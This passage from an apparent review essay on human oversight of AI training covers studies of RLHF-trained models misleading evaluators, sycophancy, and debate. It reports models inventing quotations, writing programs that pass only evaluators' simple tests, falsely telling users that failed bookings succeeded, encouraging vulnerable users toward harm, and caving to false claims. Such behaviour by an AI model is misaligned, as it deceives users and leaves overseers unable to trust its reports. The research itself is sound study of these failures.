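| False positive rate, % | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each story question had a single wrong option, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments.

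The other figures show where the extra approval went. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. If A is the approval rate, E the error rate and C the share of outputs that are correct, then

share of outputs wrong but approved = (A + E − C) / 2.

With the general reward, A rose by 9.4 points, E rose by 7.4 and C fell by 1.8, so the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 18.6 / 2 = 9.3 points. Wrong answers therefore accounted for almost all of the increase in approvals. The same is true of the programs, where wrong but approved outputs rose by about 14 per hundred if correctness stayed constant. With the task-specific reward, people approved about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and about 5 fewer correct ones.

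The evaluators were weak judges of the stories from the start, with an error rate not far below the 50% that a coin toss would give. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%.

Chance alone could explain the six-point rise in approval. The false positive rates are better evidence, because each rests on roughly 100 questions and rose by at least 18 points. Error rates also rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% of those with the general reward and 90% of the programmers. But there were only ten programmers, and the result for that group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

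Carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors. The judges used the full three minutes on the stories for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote a few more tests. They also became more confident in their mistakes. After training, they approved more of the wrong story answers with 100% confidence, while the added approvals of wrong programs mostly came with 75% confidence.

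### How the wrong answers got through

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might defend one option and then switch to the other, or quote something irrelevant. After training, it kept to one line of argument, made subtler reasoning errors and supported its answer with selected or invented quotations that seemed to fit.

In one story, a doctor examines an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. The correct explanation is that Parks's people have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both versions of the model chose the other option, that Parks's disguise was too good, and both backed it with a supposed quotation in which the doctor admires Parks's health. The person judging the starting model objected that this evidence did not support the answer, but the person judging the trained model thought it did so directly.

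When checking programs, evaluators first looked for common errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. Evaluators found them hard to read, so they tested them instead, but their tests were simple, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's version passed 58.1% of the full test set, and an evaluator who read it noticed a missing condition. The trained model's version passed only 32.6% of the full set but passed all three of the evaluator's tests.

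Passing simple tests follows directly from the programming reward. The tangled code is more surprising, because the reward did not depend on readability.

### Training on the true answers

An appendix describes a control run in which Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with true correctness, rewarding the model only for choosing the correct option or passing every test. People then judged 160 of the 250 questions.

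Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than with the flawed rewards. On the stories, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the arguments never became persuasive and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

The control suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage, because reinforcement learning on the true answers did not have the same effect. A developer who compared the story models by human approval would have chosen the wrong one, preferring the model trained on a flawed reward to the one trained on correct answers.

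### The probe that did no better than chance

Developers who can't trust their judges might examine the model's internal activity instead. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe that Anthropic researchers had published earlier in 2024. Building the probe takes only two short examples, one in which an AI assistant says it is helpful and one in which it says it isn't. The difference between the model's internal activity on the two examples gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far the activity for that output lies along it.

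In the Anthropic team's tests, the probe achieved an almost perfect AUROC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's single direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result, but the method still did about as well as guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

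They concluded that deliberately deceptive models are a poor test for detectors meant to catch unintended deception. This seems right, but the probe's failure is not evidence that the model was hiding what it knew. A sleeper agent has two modes, and a probe can succeed by detecting which one is active. A seven-billion-parameter model that writes a faulty program may have failed to solve the problem, in which case it has no knowledge of the fault for a probe to find.

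### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was so unlike ordinary RLHF that its results provide little evidence about it. They posted the critique in December 2025, and it later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They object to this particular evidence, but accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user approval.

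They had planned to build on the original experiment and began by running its code with the general reward. As originally reported, the reward rose and accuracy slipped. But their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's released starting model chose B in 88.5% of cases, which that team had not known.

Chandna and colleagues then found that the code had kept only the opening few hundred tokens of each story. Its limit was 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the model in the experiment, can take in 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions and asked whether the cut version still contained enough to determine the answer. In about 88% of the training examples, it didn't. A model that answered correctly whenever the text allowed and guessed otherwise would have scored about 12 + 88 / 2 = 56%. The starting model already scored about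 52%, so reading more carefully could improve its score very little.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. This is an extreme case of the judge with a restricted view in Lang and colleagues' theorem. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had not read the whole story either, but they had aids. One was a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, while the new training had no check for invented quotations.

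The critique's claim that the paper never mentions these features is slightly unfair, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs and doesn't include the story. But the same table omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, even though that model received the opening, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The table also doesn't show how short the opening was.

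The missing text was less serious for the programs. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why evaluators found them hard to read. They ran no new training on the programs, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect there.

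### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general reward after making several changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original had chosen first and argued afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to ask for a judgement of correctness and describe a checker that marks quotations as genuine or not.

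Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To measure how much of the gain came from the full text, the researchers shortened the stories again and kept the other changes.

| Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut | About 50% | Yes |
| New | Full | About 72% | No |
| New | Cut | Near chance | No |

The full text clearly made most of the difference to accuracy. But it can't fully explain why the reward hacking disappeared, because the hacking was already gone in the last row, where the text was still missing. The critique's summary nevertheless attributes the hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. Each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They reasonably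 point out that the original result looks fragile whichever change removed the hacking.

The "No" in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell, but a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. If its reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, it is earning a higher score without doing the task better, perhaps by arguing more persuasively for its guesses. The original study used human evaluators to detect this, and the rerun had none.

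### What counts as unintended

The original authors replied in the December 2025 version of the critique that the missing story was a deliberate part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article simulates a realistic weak judge. They also noted that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

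Their own results give the first argument some support. People who had the story and three minutes misjudged 41–43% of the starting model's answers, not far from the 50% expected of someone without the story. But they could at least look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. And a developer would normally let a reward model read the document, even if the people who trained it had only skimmed it.

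The other disagreement concerns intention. Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from experiments that deliberately build in deception, writing that theirs "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". In the reply, they described the study as a *model organism*, an artificial case made for studying a fault, and said its flawed rewards were part of the design. They said the deception was still unintended, because they had never asked for it, shown the model examples of it or rewarded it explicitly. A reward that a model can exploit does not by itself make the exploitation intentional. They acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree.

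This defence works for the deception, since nobody told the model to invent quotations. It doesn't work for the claim about standard practice, because the researchers gave the model stories without the answers and a reward that could not depend on the story, then found that it argued well for guesses. The result is a fair demonstration of what can happen when a judge can't see the evidence, but a poor guide to how often RLHF does this when the reward model has the relevant text.

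The control run probably used the same shortened stories, since the appendix describes no change except to the reward. Correctness still rose, so the cuts had not made learning impossible, though the gain may have come from the few answerable questions or from clues in the wording of the options. The false positive rate rose much less, so missing text in the model's own input was not enough to produce persuasive wrong answers without a reward for sounding right. The reward model's lack of the story is therefore the more serious of the two faults.

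For the programs, the control model is evidence against the critique. It presumably had the same cropped descriptions and 384-token limit, yet it improved at the task, and people's confidence in their judgements of its work was better founded. The limit alone is therefore unlikely to explain why people approved so many more wrong programs after the other model was trained on the two simple tests. This makes the programming result the study's best evidence. It comes from only ten evaluators and an artificial reward, but that reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another.

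Chandna and colleagues argue that the measured effects are probably much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce, and for the stories their argument is convincing. The human results are not in dispute, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming task.

Neither team ran the experiment that would best distinguish between their explanations. In it, both the model and the reward model would see the full story, but the reward model would be trained on the verdicts of people who had only three minutes. The reward model could then learn either to check answers against the story or to predict what a hurried reader would approve. Repeating the human evaluation afterwards would show which the trained model had exploited.

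### Later experiments with AI judges

There seems to be no later replication with human evaluators, but experiments with AI judges show that a judge can be exploited even when it has all the relevant text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult competition-style maths problems. A smaller Gemini model read each question and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

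In the version without a debating opponent, accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, above the 67% the judge scored when solving the problems itself. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to correctness. Training on true answers reached about 77%. The model exploited an even weaker judge faster. As in the Codenames experiment, the model learned much of what the judge could teach it before it learned to exploit the judge. This makes the basic claim of Wen and colleagues more plausible, but their models barely improved before people began to approve more of the models' mistakes.

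Rewarding a model only for being persuasive can also lead it to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small Qwen models earned their reward solely by changing a simulated listener's beliefs. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, they went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Persuasion was the assigned task, so we cannot infer from this whether models rewarded for correct answers will start to mislead. The setup is closer to the story experiment as the critique describes it, where the judge can assess only how convincing an argument sounds.

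Whether a judge's mistakes affect a model's work on new questions seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with language models as judges. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, answered factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

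Students hardly carried a judge's mistakes about individual answers over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows how well the student had learned that judge's particular errors. On new questions, the difference was three points. Preferences about the form of answers did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the student gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This may help explain how Wen and colleagues' models could fool people on unfamiliar questions, because inventing a quotation or arguing confidently and consistently is a matter of form, which a model can use on any question.

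A student can also learn to abstain on a whole category of questions because the judge rejected correct answers in it. Yue and Vance set one judge to accept only the answers it was most sure of, because students trained with a lenient judge never learned to abstain. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the student answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student refused to answer for 98% of the former-state capitals that it had known beforehand and that had not appeared in training. It had not forgotten them, since it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

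To check the cause, they took a more lenient version of the judge's verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand. The student refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 correct answers earned a reward and 90% when none did. A student can learn this kind of systematic error from very few examples. Students also exaggerated the error, refusing most of the former-state capitals for which the judge would have accepted their answer.

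Combining judges did not help, because they shared the doubt. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the students lost at least 85% of the category. The usual summary figures would not have revealed the problem, because the students gave up about as many known answers overall as students whose graders had rejected answers at random. But they gave up far more known answers about former states. A developer would have had to suspect that category in advance and test it separately.

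## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. Users who click the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply have no such incentive. They may click because the reply was correct, or only because it was kind or agreed with what they already thought. Users often can't check a reply, since many asked because they didn't know the answer. AI companies still have good reason to train on these clicks, which cost nothing and show what customers like.

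The main worry is *sycophancy*, in which an assistant seeks its user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake or praising poor work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, first *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

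OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

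OpenAI did not publish the weight of each signal, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60%, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI also published no comparison of the model trained with and without the clicks, so how much they contributed to its sycophancy is an informed guess. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

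Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

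The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on the same kind of judge whose approval the training was meant to increase. OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts. These testers were experienced designers who knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and they were the closest equivalent in the process to the experts in a sandwiching test.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try updates early, and block launches over problems with deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better measure than a click, but it still measures the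 user's approval, and a user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

### Users and paid annotators

Most published research on RLHF concerns paid annotators, who typically compare two replies to a question they have no stake in. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. It can use only tactics that work on annotators on average. Users, by contrast, have usually just told the model a good deal about what they believe and want. Studies of annotators therefore probably understate the risk of training on users' ratings, and the GPT-4o episode is weak evidence about RLHF with annotators.

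The best-known study of annotators, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used 23 features of replies, such as truthfulness and empathy, to predict which reply people had preferred in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's rating data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on the probability that a reply was preferred.

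Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who did might have been harder to persuade.

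*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison of users with annotators. The researchers used an AI grader to score how much each reply agreed with the user. They then took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more than the other reply and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less.

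| Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers playing the user (Anthropic data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, users and crowdworkers were similar, and in all three datasets the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The users differed from the crowdworkers when someone was in the wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. However, the three groups judged different conversations, and some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who was judging.

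### Simulated users, two per cent of them vulnerable

Williams and colleagues studied training on user ratings in a controlled experiment. They used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters as the assistant and language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the assistant, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

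In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. They gave the assistant poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them falsely that the booking had succeeded. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they felt drawn to drugs, violence or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. It had already been through safety training and almost never did this at first, but it changed after only a few rounds of training on users' ratings.

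All the users in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they reduced the share of such users to as little as 2%. Background notes implied that this minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that everyone else was independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else sensible advice, which could earn it the highest rating from both groups. In further tests, it also learned to target the minority when their notes differed in other ways.

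The fault is hard to find because it appears mainly with vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests, including two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored no worse than before training, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

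The first remedy, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, did little to reduce the harm even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The second remedy, having another AI model discard harmful conversations before training, helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

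The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward the same things. It does show that such people can affect what a model learns even if they are uncommon.

### Mistaken users and users who want something else

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user missed a failure or wanted something the developers didn't. The person booking a ticket was a novice who couldn't see that the booking had failed, and showing them the failure would correct the rating. The therapy users knew what they were getting, but they wanted encouragement that the developers wanted the assistant to refuse. More information might not change their ratings, because they and the developers disagree about what the task is.

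Conceding to a user is not always a fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound. An assistant that gives shorter answers because someone asked for them meets only the first two. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only where the assistant should have corrected or resisted the user.

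Where the developers and the user want different things, a test score partly measures how far the model follows the developers' values.

### How far current models give way

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) showed thirteen models correct student solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, claimed that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. Counting only problems that a model had solved itself, the rate of rejecting correct work ranged from 1.6% for the best model to 50.0% for the worst. Disagreement from a professor and an answer key would be a reasonable ground for doubt. The study also had no comparison with a neutral question, so the pressure may not account for every failure.

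Models give in more often in long arguments. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was sure of something false and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. They said a model had collapsed when it asserted the false claim as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of 100 factual questions on which each commercial model collapsed.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
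|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |

These figures include the 2–8% of questions that a model did not answer correctly at first. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own.

Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in to a user and its reasoning could be read. In 50–89% of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed with a user that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this is what we would expect from a model that has the right answer and gives the one its user will approve.

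*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more natural conversations, with five messages from a simulated user, and scored sycophancy separately from warmth. Eight recent models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that had already made another model fail.

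An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the failures to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The instruction supplied no facts, so most of the sycophancy was not due to ignorance. But it also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem but left more sycophancy (24.9% for Gemini), and the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Anthropic reported a milder version of the same trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or moralising.

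Information about the user can make a model more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its sycophancy worse.

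Comparing rates from different tests makes little sense. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier research in which just phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured rate.

### Are the ratings to blame?

None of these tests can show that ratings caused the sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the versions developers had released from each stage of training. After the models had trained on example conversations, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of whether models give up correct answers, it lowered the score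 for two of the three models.

One of the largest increases came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which didn't use preferences. During that stage, the model OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to share its user's opinions. The test counts any agreement on politics or philosophy, though, so a higher score isn't always a fault.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models. Before the models were trained as assistants, they largely did not abandon an answer when the user objected, but every version showed this behaviour afterwards. Yang and colleagues found high rates even before assistant training. The results may differ because models at that stage respond erratically to conversation and the two teams tested them differently. Both studies suggest that a model can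 become sycophantic without training on ratings.

This is good evidence that ratings aren't the only cause, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. The models in Yang and colleagues' study had only three to eight billion parameters, and many of their example conversations came from larger models that had been through preference training and could have passed on what they learned from it. Neither study tested a reward based on users' clicks, like the one OpenAI had added.

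A model could also benefit from flattery when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers a company that wants its model to look reliable and users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Users then check answers close to their own views less often, and under some conditions this alone makes sycophancy the best strategy. The same could happen with user ratings if people give a thumbs-down mainly to errors they notice. In this theory, checking every answer equally often wouldn't make the model honest, because the model would then benefit from exaggerating.

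### What ordinary feedback gets right

Developers keep using human feedback because much of it is sound. OpenAI noted, while explaining its mistake, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can often tell when a program crashes or a reply ignores their question, and training on complaints about these failures should make an assistant more useful. In the Meta data, people's preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, so rewarding agreement in those cases also rewarded accuracy.

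Sharma and colleagues' results support this too. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. In a harder test, they asked a model for 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and had the reward model choose one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model chose some truthful replies but missed many that a better judge would have found. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two forms of sycophancy increased.

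There is less evidence for training on users' clicks in particular. People rate assistants trained with RLHF more highly, but a flattering assistant would also earn higher ratings, as the A/B test of GPT-4o showed. OpenAI called the clicks "often useful" but did not publish how much they had improved its models' accuracy. Clicks are probably more informative when users soon find out whether an answer worked, as they do with code, than when they must take the answer on trust.

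## Giving the novice help: debate, critique and guided questions

Developers can keep the novice as judge but provide help, such as a second model that points out mistakes or a series of easier questions. This help may make the novice's verdicts more accurate. But a model trained on those verdicts may not learn the task any better, because the remaining mistakes may still be predictable enough for the model to learn. Few experiments have tested this by training a model.

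### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards each copy for winning. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. When a debater makes a false claim, its opponent can point out the mistake, and the judge may be able to follow the correction even if they couldn't have found the mistake alone.

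Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in every role. They used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' trial, and each question had one correct and one wrong answer. Two debaters read the story, but the judge did not. The judge first stated a probability for each answer, and the debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software confirmed came from the story. After every round, the judge updated the probabilities and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

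The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends up 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. Being 95% sure of the wrong answer costs more than four points, and answering "fifty-fifty" at once scores −1. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability given to their own side, so in this example the honest debater gets −0.32 and the dishonest one −2.32.

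For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues designed this setup, called *consultancy*, as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears only from a model trained to win approval.

### Judges who had not read the story

Nineteen people took part, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. In a second version, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers.

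In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on the same kind of stories, with language models making all the arguments. They generated up to 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

| Judges and debaters | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
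|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84 | 74 | About 50 |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78 | 80 | About 50 |
| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 76 | 54 | 48 |

The "about 50" is inferred from the judges' opening probabilities, which were nearly always close to even. The ten-point advantage of human debate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges' average score under the scoring rule was −0.89 with human debaters and −1.24 with a human adviser. Because continuing carried a penalty, judges with an adviser would have scored better on average by saying "fifty-fifty" at the start than by asking questions.

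With a human adviser, 52% of the wrong verdicts happened because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. After human debates, 46% happened because the honest debater overlooked useful evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%). This probably explains why judges did no better with a GPT-4 debate than with a single GPT-4 adviser.

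The most encouraging result from Khan and colleagues is that a model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. However, the researchers increased persuasiveness by selecting among drafts, which exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than training does.

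Both experiments also relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to tell.

### Judges who see everything but do not understand it

The judges of the stories lacked information, and quotations gave them some of it in a form they could understand as well as the debaters could. A judge who lacks skill is harder to help. Someone who can't program can already see every line of a program, so quoting a line tells them nothing new. The debaters have to explain what the line does, and the judge has to choose between two explanations without being able to check either. Debate might still help by narrowing the disagreement, for instance to whether a loop runs three times or four.

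Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of judge, using language models in every role. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the questions depended on an article that only the debaters could read. In the others, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

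Debate beat a single adviser on every dataset, but this is a weak comparison because the adviser was wrong half the time. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat answering with no help, except for the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge did worse than it had alone, as did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than assess debates. They did not train any model on the verdicts.

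A team at New York University used five judges with no programming experience to create a real gap in skill. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the program would produce. They could search the web, and either two models debated the answer or a single model defended one side. The team ran two small pilots, each with ten debates and ten single-model sessions on four questions.

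GPT-4 Turbo couldn't argue competently for wrong answers on the easier problems. For the second pilot, the team chose harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus, but the models made too many mistakes whichever side they defended. Claude also refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The team dropped the project in that form.

The judges did well even with a single adviser, which the team took as a sign that the test was invalid, not as evidence against debate. An experiment can show that an opponent protects the judge only if the adviser can fool the judge when unopposed. This explanation seems right, but it leaves open whether debate can help people who lack a skill. Current models program and argue far better than those of 2024, so a new attempt would probably be more informative, provided the models agreed to argue for wrong answers.

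Debate has had some success outside fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from 2025, reports that debate beat a single adviser across all types of judge in tests that included factual claims about COVID-19. Unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, these judges may already have had opinions.

### Is help better than believing the model?

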